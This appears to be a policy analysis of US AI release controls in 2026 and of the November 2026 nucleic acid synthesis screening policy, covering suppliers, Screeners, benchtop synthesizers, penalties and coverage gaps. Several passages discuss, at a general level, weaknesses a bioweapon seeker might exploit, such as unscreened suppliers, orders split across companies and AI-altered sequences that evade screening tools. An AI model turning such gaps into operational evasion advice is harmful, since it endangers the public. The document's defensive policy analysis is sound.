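Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and a regulation about military intelligence users abroad, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*. The letter said military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models, according to a Reuters report cited in Kim's (2026) *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*.

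A senior official gave a different explanation in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, blaming Anthropic's response to vulnerabilities in Fable 5. Neither account mentions biology. Anthropic had already limited Fable's abilities. The America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, describes Fable as a version of Mythos with reduced abilities in areas including hacking and biology.

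The government did not publish the letter or say what level of capability would lead to another one. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

Anthropic could not lawfully ignore the letter. Wilful violations of the 2018 act carry fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote on 30 June that Anthropic no longer needed a licence. The models returned the next day.

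Commerce could try the same approach with a model that was dangerous in biology, but export controls are poorly suited to that risk because they restrict access by foreigners, and a person planning a biological attack could be American. If a company could reliably check its customers' nationality, it could obey such a letter and keep offering the model to everyone in the United States.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

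OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still unavailable. The government asked OpenAI to release it to a small group of partners first. OpenAI agreed and told officials who the partners were. On 8 July the administration approved a broad release, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

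The request had no stated legal basis. The voluntary framework did not yet exist, so there was no agreed trigger, test or time limit. OpenAI said it had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities, but it did not name a particular risk in the statement quoted by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The June order suggests that hacking was the main concern, though officials may have considered biology too.

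OpenAI did not have to agree, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank regards the export controls as an implicit threat to every developer. OpenAI may have had other reasons to stay on good terms with the government. According to RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, OpenAI described cooperation as the best route to a wider release but said this kind of access process should not become the "long-term default".

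### Changes since September 2026

On 29 September Trump announced a voluntary safety pact with leading AI companies. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with the companies instead of regulating them. Trump asked for "tremendous self-policing", but by early November the White House had not said how it would check that companies were keeping their promises.

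In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Trump has also asked his science advisory council for a report on AI risks. These steps may lead to new rules, but they have not restored the 2023 order's reporting requirement.

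The June framework remained secret. In October, the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the public still did not know which models the framework covered, who had seen it or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

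The Office of Representative Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026), a House bill that Congress has not passed, would address in law the danger that an AI model could help someone develop or release a biological weapon. It excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, so only what the model adds to that information would count.

### Comparison with the 2023 provisions

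None of the four main types of provision in the 2023 AI order has returned in its original form.

| | Under the 2023 AI order | In December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Developers of the largest models had to report training plans, security measures and test results | Developers may share information and give access to models | Absent |
| Biological model threshold | 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | None | Absent |
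| Government testing | Agencies had to write testing guidelines and plan testing tools | CAISI tests models by agreement; the NSA leads decisions on a classified hacking test | Replaced by something different |
| Published findings | Agencies had to produce guidelines and studies, but companies' results went only to the government | CAISI publishes draft methods, but stopped publishing reports on models in June 2026 | Replaced by something different |

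The new arrangements differ from Biden's 2023 order, which required companies to send the government information but not to hand over a model or wait for a review before releasing it. They are sometimes mistaken for a revival of Biden's rules. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, wrote that the June 2026 review "closely mirrors" the requirement Trump had revoked.

Suppose a company trains a very large closed model that is average at hacking but unusually good at solving problems in virus experiments. Under the 2023 order, the company would have had to report its plans and the results of its biological tests. Today the government might learn the same things from a CAISI evaluation, if the company has an agreement and CAISI tests for that ability. The NSA's hacking test would probably not flag the model. Officials could still ask the company to delay the release, but only if they knew of the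 problem.

### Stronger powers without published rules

Some observers think the government now has more power over AI developers than the 2023 order gave it. That order did not stop any release, whereas in June 2026 the administration took two models off the market and delayed the general release of a third. The Center for American Progress calls Biden's requirements small by comparison. It argues that Trump's steps together amount to a licensing system, though none does on its own.

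Similar criticism comes from the right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the June order a de facto licensing regime and treats the two June interventions as confirmation. The America First Policy Institute is more favourable. It says OpenAI and others already gave trusted users early access to powerful models, and that the order standardises this practice and lets the government learn about new capabilities sooner.

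Others stress that little of this power rests on known rules. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that it was an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", as quoted by PYMNTS. He said officials had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts they needed. Fortune (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objecting to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Fortune also reports that smaller developers fear the system will favour the large companies that take part in the discussions.

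De Mooy accepts that the government may need to review powerful models before release, but wants it to publish what triggers a review and how long one can last. Developers should receive written reasons and be able to appeal, and they should be free to release a model by default if the review runs past its time limit. The government could still keep some information secret. In export rules, it has long published technical thresholds, such as the performance of computer hardware, while keeping its own assessments classified.

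The administration could also abandon these checks at any time without changing any law, either by no longer asking companies to delay releases or by letting CAISI's testing dwindle. The 2023 order was not durable either, but it was public, so everyone could see which duties ended when Trump revoked it. If officials dropped biological testing from an unpublished framework, the public might never find out.

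The government has shown that it can stop the release of an AI model, which the 2023 order did not attempt. But it has lost a regular source of information about biological risk, and its power to intervene is much less useful if officials do not know when to use it.

### Models built for biology

The gap is wider for biological design models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences and can propose new ones. The 2023 order set a lower reporting threshold for them. EvolutionaryScale trained its protein model ESM3 with about 10²⁴ operations, ten times the biological threshold but a hundredth of the general one. Even under Biden, though, Commerce left these models out of the permanent reporting rule it proposed.

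The federal government does not currently require developers of biological AI models to report to it or submit models for testing. CAISI has announced agreements with companies known mainly for general models. One of them, Google DeepMind, also makes biological models, but NIST did not mention any in its announcement. The June order's test is for hacking, and its framework excludes open models, which include many biological design tools.

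Export controls are unlikely to replace the 2023 order's checks, because they generally do not apply to software that anyone can freely obtain. Returning to a single threshold for computing power would not help much either. De Mooy notes that another bill before Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, far more than ESM3 needed.

Two federal programmes cover AI in biology. In July NIST began a testing programme whose first phase includes genomics (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). The programme compares how well models perform and is not a safety check. The July policy on high-risk research provides only for monitoring of most AI design work, so DNA screening remains the government's main chance to stop a dangerous design.

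## How the November 2026 screening policy works

The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026 to replace the 2024 framework. The policy is also known as NSTM-6, where NSTM stands for National Science and Technology Memorandum. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) mentions the previous memorandum in the series, which set research budget priorities for 2028.

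Like the framework, the 2026 screening policy requires people and organisations that take federal life sciences money to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that meet federal conditions. The main change is that NIST verifies the suppliers' screening and HHS publishes a list of those that qualify, instead of relying on a declaration signed by the supplier, as the framework did.

Most of this screening system does not exist yet. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and NIST has to write many of the rules that suppliers will follow.

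### Who does what

According to NTI, recipients and subrecipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesizers, only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". A subrecipient might be a partner university that receives part of another university's grant.

CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, an explainer from a company that trains research staff, describes the duty similarly. Both accounts apply the duty to the funding recipient, whereas NIH's current award terms restrict only purchases made with NIH money. If agencies adopt the broader version in their awards, a laboratory with a federal grant could no longer use a private gift to buy from an unlisted company.

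An Adherent Supplier can be a DNA company, a manufacturer of benchtop machines or a third-party vendor. These businesses can meet the requirements individually or jointly, so a reseller could presumably check the customer while the company making the DNA has the sequence screened.

A Screener is a service or tool that checks orders for sequences of concern. Previously, suppliers could choose any software and judge for themselves whether it was good enough. They will have to send their orders to a Screener that NIST has verified.

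HHS maintains the public list of Adherent Suppliers with the Department of Agriculture. The two departments already share the regulation of select agents, some of which threaten crops or livestock. Federal authorities such as the FBI receive reports about flagged orders.

The public list of approved suppliers also shows which suppliers are missing from it, which could help an attacker. Monrad and colleagues want policies and disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that an attacker cannot easily tell which suppliers might let a dangerous order through. The list is of limited use to an attacker because an unlisted company may still screen its orders, and funded laboratories could not follow the rule without some such list.

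### An order for a harmless gene

Suppose a university laboratory with a federal grant wants a 1,200-nucleotide gene for a fluorescent protein, which makes cells glow under a microscope. Once the policy is fully in force, the laboratory first checks that the supplier is on the HHS list. It does not have to assess the supplier's screening itself, which it would have no practical way to do.

The supplier verifies the customer, which CITI Program calls "know your customer", a term from banking. This will probably take little time for a university that has ordered before.

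The policy applies screening to orders of 50 nucleotides or more, so the supplier submits the sequence to a Screener, which checks it under NIST's standards for identifying sequences of concern. The fluorescent protein gene should not match any, because fluorescent proteins come from animals such as jellyfish and play no part in disease. The supplier then makes the DNA, ships it and keeps the required records for at least eight years. The laboratory should keep its own proof of purchase, as NIH's terms already require.

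The researcher may notice no difference from an order placed in 2024, unless the laboratory's usual supplier is not on the list.

The policy's figure of 50 nucleotides, as both explainers describe it, is the minimum length of an order that has to go to a Screener, so an order of 60 nucleotides is covered. By contrast, the 2024 framework's figure of 200 was the length of each stretch that a supplier had to compare with known sequences. A separate technical choice determines how short a match inside a 1,200-nucleotide gene should raise an alarm. A setting that is too sensitive will flag many harmless genes, while one that is too lax will let an attacker hide a dangerous stretch inside a longer order.

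### What happens when a Screener flags an order

Suppose the same university orders a gene from a regulated bacterium to develop a diagnostic test, and the Screener flags it. The supplier then looks more closely at the match and the customer, as members of the industry consortium IGSC already do.

According to NTI, suppliers must report concerns that they cannot resolve, which implies that they can fill a flagged order once they have resolved any concerns. The policy also requires verified Screeners to report flagged orders directly to federal authorities, so the government can learn of a flagged order even if the supplier does not report it.

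The second route matters because a supplier has commercial reasons to stay quiet. Direct reports could also help officials notice a customer whose orders several companies had found suspicious, provided the reports identify the customer and someone compares them.

But officials may also receive many reports about legitimate scientists. The diagnostic laboratory in the example has done nothing wrong, but its order might still appear in a federal file. How often this happens will depend on how precisely NIST defines a sequence of concern and on what a Screener must include in a report. NIST is to standardise the timelines and procedures. Suppliers disagreed in 2025 about which orders should be reported at all, so that is one of the more useful questions NIST could settle.

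Suppliers must keep records of their screening and their dealings with the customer for at least eight years. Members of the industry consortium already do this, so the change mainly affects other companies.

### NIST's standards, list and tests

NIST writes the standards for screening and for verifying Screeners. It also maintains the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for determining them.

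The new policy fills a gap in the 2024 framework, which gave suppliers no list of dangerous sequences from unregulated organisms. In its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (Federal Register, 2023), HHS had already set the goal of expanding screening, as knowledge and methods improved, to all sequences recognised as contributing to disease or toxicity. NIST now has to turn that goal into criteria a computer can apply.

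A national list should make screening more consistent, but suppliers will share any mistakes in it. If NIST leaves out a dangerous sequence, every Screener that checks only the official list will miss it. Under the framework, a supplier with unusually good software might have caught it. Screeners can guard against such omissions by searching for more than the minimum, although each extra alarm costs money and annoys customers.

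NIST can build on its existing test sequences, which an evaluation cited by EBRC (2025) found effective and in line with the industry's reading of the guidance. This is good evidence that NIST can test whether software finds the sequences suppliers were already expected to find. It is weaker evidence that NIST can test screening of short orders, newly listed sequences or proteins that an AI model has redesigned, all of which need new test material.

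Under the policy, NIST also "red-teams" Screeners and suppliers, which in screening generally means trying to get a dangerous order past their defences, for instance by disguising the sequence or inventing a plausible customer. These tests can find failures that a fixed set of sequences would miss, such as an employee who accepts a weak explanation. Monrad and colleagues want 90% of suppliers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests like these by 2030. NIST's results could show how far the industry is from that target.

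The standards will need regular revision. Monrad and colleagues report that new techniques can assemble genomes from short oligonucleotides, so screening only gene-length orders is not enough. They add that AI agents are now so capable that many current screening protocols may be inadequate without patches. These warnings carry some weight because they come from a funder that has made DNA screening one of its main causes and says it would give screening a lower priority if the method became much less reliable. The policy's lower length threshold responds to the first problem, and NIST's algorithm and red-team tests could respond to the second.

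In August 2026 Mehta and Hopkins had recommended much of this design. They wanted a larger American industry of third-party screening companies and enforceable requirements built on NIST's benchmarks, which measure what a screening system can detect. They also recommended alignment with international ISO standards, which would spare suppliers from meeting different tests in different countries. One danger they discussed was regulatory capture, in which the regulated companies gain too much influence over the rules. NIST is exposed to that danger because the companies whose products it will verify have much of the expertise it needs.

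### New benchtop synthesizers

Under the policy, new benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, must run only jobs that a verified Screener has authorised. Federally funded laboratories may buy these machines only from Adherent Suppliers.

If the university laboratory in the first example owned such a machine, a researcher would enter the fluorescent protein gene and the machine would submit the sequence for screening. It would start printing only after receiving approval. If the sequence were flagged, the machine would not print it unless the Screener authorised the job.

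The policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. Some laboratories may want this because their designs are secret or their network is unreliable. Offline use is also the most delicate part of the rule, because software on a disconnected machine cannot query an outside service and a determined user has time to tamper with it. The exception's value will depend on NIST's conditions, such as how many jobs a machine can run before it has to reconnect.

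The policy goes further than the built-in screening planned under the 2024 framework by requiring an independently verified Screener to authorise each job. Manufacturers may find this difficult. Monrad and colleagues, who know the field well, wrote the day after the policy came out that, as far as they could tell, nobody was working full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers.

The policy is weaker on machines that laboratories already own. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, cites Johns Hopkins biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall's concern that the policy covers only new machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs but does not require them to. The framework had tried to reach some older machines through checks on sales of the chemicals they use.

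### Penalties for buyers

The policy includes the penalties that the 2025 research order required: possible liability under the False Claims Act, immediate loss of funding, and up to five years of ineligibility. An agency can also count one researcher's violation against the whole institution.

If a researcher uses a laboratory credit card to order a gene from an unlisted company because it is cheaper, the university's other grants could be at risk, even if it knew nothing about the purchase. A sensible university would therefore block unlisted suppliers in its purchasing system and tell researchers not to go around it. The policy presumably aims to have employers monitor their own accounts in this way because an agency cannot watch every laboratory.

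The public list makes these penalties easier to defend, because a university can check it before buying. It also makes it harder for a university to plead ignorance. The False Claims Act covers reckless disregard of the truth as well as deliberate lies, so a university that never checked the list would be in a worse position than one that relied on it and was misled.

The five-year penalty is a maximum, and agencies can choose a lighter response. Nobody yet knows how they will treat a first mistake involving a harmless gene. Researchers might avoid ordering DNA they legitimately need if agencies routinely threatened an institution's funding over small errors, but the terms would gradually lose their effect if agencies never imposed a serious penalty.

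The sanctions NTI describes apply to recipients of federal funding. A supplier that falls short risks only its sales to funded laboratories.

### The timetable and the rules until October 2027

The policy phases in over 340 days, according to 王. Counted from 5 November 2026, that period ends on 11 October 2027. NTI also says the policy takes full effect in October 2027.

NIST needs standards before it can verify Screeners, and suppliers cannot use a verified Screener until it has done so. HHS then needs time to confirm which suppliers qualify. The duty for buyers to use listed suppliers comes last, because it makes sense only once the list has enough companies to meet their needs. A delay at NIST would therefore delay every later step.

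The whole phase-in lasts only about 11 months, less than the 12 to 18 months that EBRC had allowed for developing a test of customer screening alone. Sequence screening should be ready sooner because NIST already has test material, so customer screening looks more likely to cause a delay, unless officials did much of the work before November.

Until the purchasing duty begins, researchers have to check the terms of their existing awards. NIH's terms already cover successors to the 2024 framework, but no supplier can fully qualify under the new policy until the new system is running. The practical course for an NIH grantee is therefore to keep using suppliers that have declared they follow the 2024 framework, and to keep the purchase records. The Department of Energy's award term names only the 2024 framework. The department could change that term, but the policy's publication does not by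 itself change signed awards.

CITI Program says the policy replaces the 2024 framework but will supersede the relevant parts of the voluntary 2023 HHS guidance only once the policy is fully implemented. Suppliers and users can keep following that guidance until then.

The framework's stricter stage had formally begun three weeks before the White House replaced it. Because of the long phase-in, similar requirements will now take full effect about a year later, which in practice gives laboratories and suppliers another year to prepare. The new requirements should be much better enforced.

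### NIST's budget and the burden on universities

NTI quotes the policy as making NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". Government documents often use this phrase because an agency can spend only what Congress gives it, but every other part of this system depends on NIST. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, welcomed the move from voluntary screening to verification as real progress. According to 王, he also said that NIST had a great deal to do in a short time and that its funding was uncertain. 王 reports that the government gave NIST the job without enough money for it.

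In 2025, EBRC recommended that the government direct and fund NIST to work with the private sector to improve the definition of a sequence of concern. The White House has now directed NIST to do this work but has not guaranteed the funding.

If the money does not arrive, NIST could postpone its work without violating the policy. Agencies would then have to delay the purchasing rule or enforce it while few suppliers had qualified. They might also rely on suppliers' declarations, which would bring back the weakness the policy was meant to fix. NIST could reduce these problems by starting with sequence screening and adding red-team tests later. That would resemble EBRC's earlier advice to verify what was already measurable and add the rest in stages.

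Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who supports the policy, expects it to create an enormous amount of work for institutions' biosafety officers, the staff responsible for keeping biological research safe. Universities will have to find out which laboratories buy DNA, move them to listed suppliers, record the purchases, and check any new benchtop machine before it arrives. CITI Program advises institutions to start looking at how the requirements affect them before the purchasing deadlines.

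The burden will depend largely on HHS's list of suppliers. If HHS lists the big suppliers early, most researchers can keep buying where they already do, since the consortium's members dominate the market and already screen their orders. A university with central purchasing could then enforce much of the rule by changing a few settings. The burden would be greater at institutions where laboratories buy separately, or where researchers depend on small suppliers that take longer to qualify. Esvelt's warning is plausible for the first year, but the work should then become more routine.

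In its August 2026 science strategy, the White House said that protecting sensitive science must not unduly slow innovation. The strategy is not a reply to these complaints, and 王 quotes no official response on either NIST's funding or the extra work.

### Comparison with the 2024 framework

The Center for Health Security's *Key Policies* page lists the framework's duties for suppliers. Most of them continue under the new policy, but the government now has ways to check whether suppliers comply.

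| | 2024 framework | 2026 screening policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, who had to buy from suppliers that declared they followed the framework | Recipients and subrecipients of that funding, who must buy from listed Adherent Suppliers |
| Length threshold | Stretches of 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 from 13 October 2026 | Orders of 50 nucleotides or more |
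| Verification | The supplier's own signed declaration | NIST verifies Screeners and tests both Screeners and suppliers; HHS publishes the list |
| Sequences of concern | Best matches to regulated organisms, with a wider definition from October 2026 but no official list of the additions | NIST maintains a list and an algorithm |
| Benchtop machines | Customer checks at sale, with built-in screening from October 2026 | New machines refuse any job that a Screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use |
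| Reporting | Suppliers report suspicious orders | Screeners report flagged orders directly, and suppliers report unresolved concerns |
| Records | At least three years | At least eight years |
| Penalties | None named in the framework | False Claims Act exposure, loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility |

The White House kept the framework's basic arrangement, in which suppliers accept safeguards in return for access to federally funded customers. It also kept the 50-nucleotide screening length, which OSTP had already planned to reach by October 2026 after starting with a longer one in the framework's first stage.

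The policy tightens verification and penalties the most. Funded researchers already had to follow a purchasing condition, and the policy makes it enforceable and adds a more reliable test of which suppliers qualify. 王 describes the earlier system as voluntary self-regulation that has now become a firm requirement. That is roughly right for suppliers, whose screening nobody checked, but less so for researchers.

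The White House no longer accepts a self-signed declaration as the main proof of good screening, and suppliers can no longer use software that no outside body has examined. The software restriction may affect small suppliers most. A company that built its own screening software could previously certify the result itself, but now it must use a verified Screener. A larger market in third-party screening could keep costs down, but a few dominant Screeners could also raise their prices.

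### A product of the August effort, or of the May 2025 order?

The documents suggest that the policy came from the 2025 research order, not from the administration's renewed biosecurity work, which The Washington Post had reported 80 days before the policy appeared. The White House issued the policy under that order, according to NTI, and its main features follow the order closely. The order required OSTP to make screening verifiable, include the order's penalties and review the text at least every four years, and the policy provides for all three.

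The July 2026 policy on dangerous research came from the same order and treats responsibility much as the screening policy does. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya wrote in The Wall Street Journal that month that researchers, institutions and funders would all be held accountable for evaluating and reporting high-risk research, Nextgov reported. Under the screening policy, one researcher's breach of the purchasing rules can count against their employer.

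Federal work on DNA synthesis security and political pressure over it also preceded the Post's article. NIST last updated *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, the web page for its programme on the misuse of synthetic DNA, on 3 August. In a June letter about AI, Ossoff had asked OSTP whether it was considering tighter standards for DNA synthesis and what traceability measures it recommended. On 11 August, Mehta and Hopkins attributed the momentum behind screening to security concerns in both parties, industry support for binding rules, and biosecurity incidents.

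In August, a White House official told the Post that the administration was working to strengthen the Biden-era framework, so the policy was already part of the activity the newspaper described. Concern about AI and the staff who had joined the White House over the summer may have helped officials finish the document, which was a year late. No public evidence shows that either changed the policy's content or date.

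In 2024 OSTP presented the framework as a way to manage the risks of AI and said it was acting on Biden's AI order, whereas the 2026 policy rests on an order about the safety of biological research. The 2026 policy may well reduce the danger from AI-assisted design, since a Screener checks a sequence regardless of who or what designed it, but it restores none of the duties that the 2023 AI order placed on AI developers.

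## What the new screening policy leaves uncovered and what Congress has proposed

The 2026 screening policy controls where recipients of federal life sciences funding can buy synthetic DNA. It does not cover private buyers, benchtop machines already in use, or orders shorter than 50 nucleotides. It also has limited influence over foreign suppliers and none over ways of making a pathogen without synthetic DNA. According to 王, Kevin Esvelt, one of the policy's supporters, told *Science* that it will make DNA harder to misuse but that some of its key wording is vague.

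Only Congress can impose a general duty on private companies to screen their orders. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would do so, and in June more than 60 technology, science and security figures called for such a law, but Congress has not passed one.

### Private buyers and their suppliers

A company, a privately funded laboratory or an individual can still buy synthetic DNA from a supplier that does not screen. The policy calls for implementation that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI notes that the policy gives no details and has no way to enforce this aim.

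Whether a listed supplier must screen its private customers' orders is less clear. NTI's summary says that suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more to qualify, but also that suppliers with both federally funded and private customers are not required to screen everyone. The requirement therefore seems to cover only orders from federally funded customers. If the government instead required listed suppliers to screen all orders, the policy would also reach most of the private market, because the largest suppliers will want to be on the list.

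Estimates of how much DNA is sold without screening are rough. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites experts who estimate that 20% of DNA orders go unscreened. That is also the share of the market outside the industry consortium IGSC, so the experts may have assumed that members screen everything and other companies screen nothing.

Recent tests provide more direct evidence that some companies are careless. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that several US companies shipped fragments of regulated viruses to home addresses without asking the buyer any questions. Emily Leproust, chief executive of Twist Bioscience, says most DNA companies are "good actors" but some are not. Twist screens its orders and competes with companies that don't, so she isn't neutral, but the tests support her claim.

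Esvelt also criticises the policy for covering only funded researchers, but he hopes it will lead suppliers to screen all their customers. That would make it harder for a skilled person working alone to obtain dangerous DNA. Whether suppliers do so depends largely on what screening costs.

### Why careful suppliers are at a disadvantage

Suppliers that screen orders pay for software and for experts to review the orders it flags. Hovde and colleagues report that the software is generally cheap, and some of it is free, but expert review costs more. Flagged orders also take longer to fill, so impatient customers may go elsewhere.

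The main benefit of screening is a lower risk of biological attack. Everyone shares that benefit, including companies that do not screen and their customers. A laboratory gains nothing extra by buying DNA from a supplier that screens, so it has little reason to pay more for it. A company that skips screening can charge less or deliver sooner. According to NTI, the policy's preamble acknowledges this problem.

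Under a funding rule, most suppliers with many federally funded customers would probably screen every order. Suppose, with invented figures, that a screening system costs $200,000 a year plus $2 per order, and that a supplier fills 10,000 orders a year, 6,000 of them from funded laboratories. Screening those 6,000 costs $212,000, and screening the other 4,000 adds only $8,000. To save that $8,000, the supplier would have to sort its customers by funding source, and a mistake could lose it its place on the federal list.

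A supplier with the same costs but only 100 funded orders would pay about $2,000 to screen each one. It would probably give up those customers and keep selling to private buyers without screening. Outside services that charge per order could change that decision by removing most of the fixed cost. Hovde and colleagues say some providers already offer "compliance in a box", which handles both sequence and customer screening.

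The funding rule is therefore likely to extend screening well beyond funded laboratories, but not to suppliers with few or no such customers. Suppliers that screen will still compete for private orders with cheaper ones that don't. This helps explain why major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation that would require screening across the whole US market, including by their rivals.

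### Benchtop machines already in use

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins objected that the policy's strict controls on benchtop synthesizers do not cover the many machines already in laboratories. The Arms Control Association had earlier been concerned that someone could use such equipment to make a dangerous pathogen or toxin in secret.

The best defence of the policy is that old machines will gradually wear out, and manufacturers can get them replaced sooner through the trade-ins and buy-backs it encourages. A compulsory recall would be harder because manufacturers would have to trace machines that had changed hands, owners would want compensation for equipment they had bought legally, and some older models may be unable to run the necessary software.

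This argument is reasonable for the long term, but a voluntary trade-in offers little protection in the first few years because it will appeal most to laboratories that want a newer machine anyway. Monrad and colleagues consider securing benchtop synthesizers necessary to meet their 2030 goals for the industry.

### Short orders and orders spread across suppliers

Esvelt considers the 50-nucleotide minimum a weakness and worries about buyers who split their orders among several suppliers. The 2024 framework did not solve either problem.

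A lower minimum would require suppliers to screen many more harmless orders and handle more false alarms, because laboratories use very short pieces of DNA every day to copy and detect genes. Fifty nucleotides is a defensible starting point if NIST lowers the figure as the tools improve. Monrad and colleagues are already supporting work on screening shorter pieces.

The policy relies mainly on Screeners' reports and suppliers' records to address orders spread across suppliers. The records could help investigators trace a purchase after an incident, but preventing an incident would require someone to compare orders placed with different suppliers before they ship. The Senate bill would require a system for comparing them.

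### How well screening tools perform

Closing gaps in coverage will help only if screening tools can recognise dangerous sequences. The best public evidence comes from NIST. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) compared six tools on 999 DNA fragments, each 200 nucleotides long. NIST took 499 from disease-linked genes in regulated bacteria and viruses, and kept only those unique to regulated organisms. The other 500 came from bacteria not known to cause disease and from viruses that infect bacteria.

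NIST removed the labels and sent the fragments to four developers, who tested their own tools. It ran the other two tools itself.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of dangerous fragments flagged) | At least 95% for every tool |
| Accuracy (share of all fragments classified correctly) | At least 97% for every tool |
| Fragments that all six tools classified correctly | 923 of 999 |
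| Dangerous fragments missed by one or two tools | 43 of 499 |
| Fragments that a majority of tools got wrong | None |

A tool with 95% sensitivity would have missed about 25 of the dangerous fragments. But the tools usually missed different fragments, and no more than two tools were wrong about any one fragment.

Many disagreements came from unclear definitions. One tool treated a fragment as part of a "housekeeping" gene, which a microbe needs for ordinary life, while NIST had counted the gene as contributing to disease. Federal guidance had never defined the term. The tools also compared the fragments with different databases. The official list and algorithm that NIST must maintain under the 2026 policy could settle many such cases.

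Shared standards may also reduce false alarms. Of the 33 false alarms in the test, 17 involved a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli* with close relatives that are regulated. An earlier version of one tool was less accurate than the others, but it caught up after its developers took part in exercises to agree on classifications and updated its database to match.

The results are encouraging, but NIST designed the test as a baseline and chose clear cases. The test fragments were four times as long as the policy's minimum order, and the test did not cover customer checks. Half of the fragments were dangerous, whereas nearly all real orders are harmless. If a tool wrongly flagged even 1% of 100,000 harmless orders, experts would have to review 1,000 of them.

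AI-designed sequences are harder for screening tools to detect. Horvitz (2026) found in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* that two of four recently patched tools reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides from AI-altered dangerous proteins. Upgraded versions of the other two also improved, but Horvitz sees an urgent need for new screening approaches.

### Pathogens made without synthetic DNA

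Gronvall also objects that the policy concentrates on synthetic DNA and doesn't cover the many ways scientists can alter DNA without having it made from scratch. She considers screening necessary but only one measure among many, and wants more resources for vaccine development, hospital preparedness and other defences that would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate.

Supporters of screening largely agree. Christine Wormuth, NTI's president, wants screening as part of a layered defence that reduces risk at several points in research and development. The other layers she mentions include managed access, which generally means giving only vetted users access to sensitive tools or data.

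Monrad and colleagues are starting a programme on other parts of the biological supply chain. It will initially cover contract research organisations, automated laboratories, live pathogens, and plasmids (small loops of DNA that scientists use to carry genes). They also want better ways to pass signs of misuse to law enforcement, because refusing an order does not by itself stop the person who placed it.

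Gronvall's objection is a good reason not to rely on screening alone, but a weaker reason not to screen DNA sales at all. Someone who cannot buy dangerous DNA has to find another source or method, which may require more skill or make them more likely to be noticed. The amount of protection depends on how difficult the alternatives are, and AI could make some of them easier.

### Suppliers abroad

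The policy has legal force only in the United States, as Gronvall points out. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening arrangements that outsiders can identify. They attribute this gap more to many governments not having considered the issue yet than to opposition.

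This figure probably overstates the problem, because it counts a tiny supplier the same as a market leader and because some companies may screen without publishing how. But an attacker needs only one willing supplier, so the smallest companies still matter.

Like the 2024 framework, the policy can influence foreign suppliers that want federally funded American customers. Mehta and Hopkins argue that a rule covering the whole US market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders, because foreign companies would have to comply to keep their American customers. The present policy has less influence because suppliers can sell to private American buyers without complying.

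China is the largest market without national screening guidance, according to Mehta and Hopkins, although major Chinese suppliers such as BGI and Tsingke Biotech belong to the IGSC and say they screen. In January 2026, Hovde and colleagues found that only one Chinese company had declared that it followed the 2024 framework. Researchers they interviewed said American biotechnology companies were sending more of their cheap bulk orders to China. The new policy will require Chinese suppliers to use a verified Screener if they want federally funded customers, but it does not affect private companies' bulk orders.

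Other governments may fill part of the gap. The European Union's proposed Biotech Act would require suppliers to screen, with audits by member states and fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. A bill in New Zealand would also make screening mandatory, but it has stalled over unrelated provisions on genetically modified organisms.

### The June 2026 open letter

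In early June 2026, researchers, executives and former officials called on Congress to make screening mandatory. Their letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), covers both DNA orders and the machines that make DNA. NSCEB (2026), the national commission on emerging biotechnology, counted 69 initial signatories.

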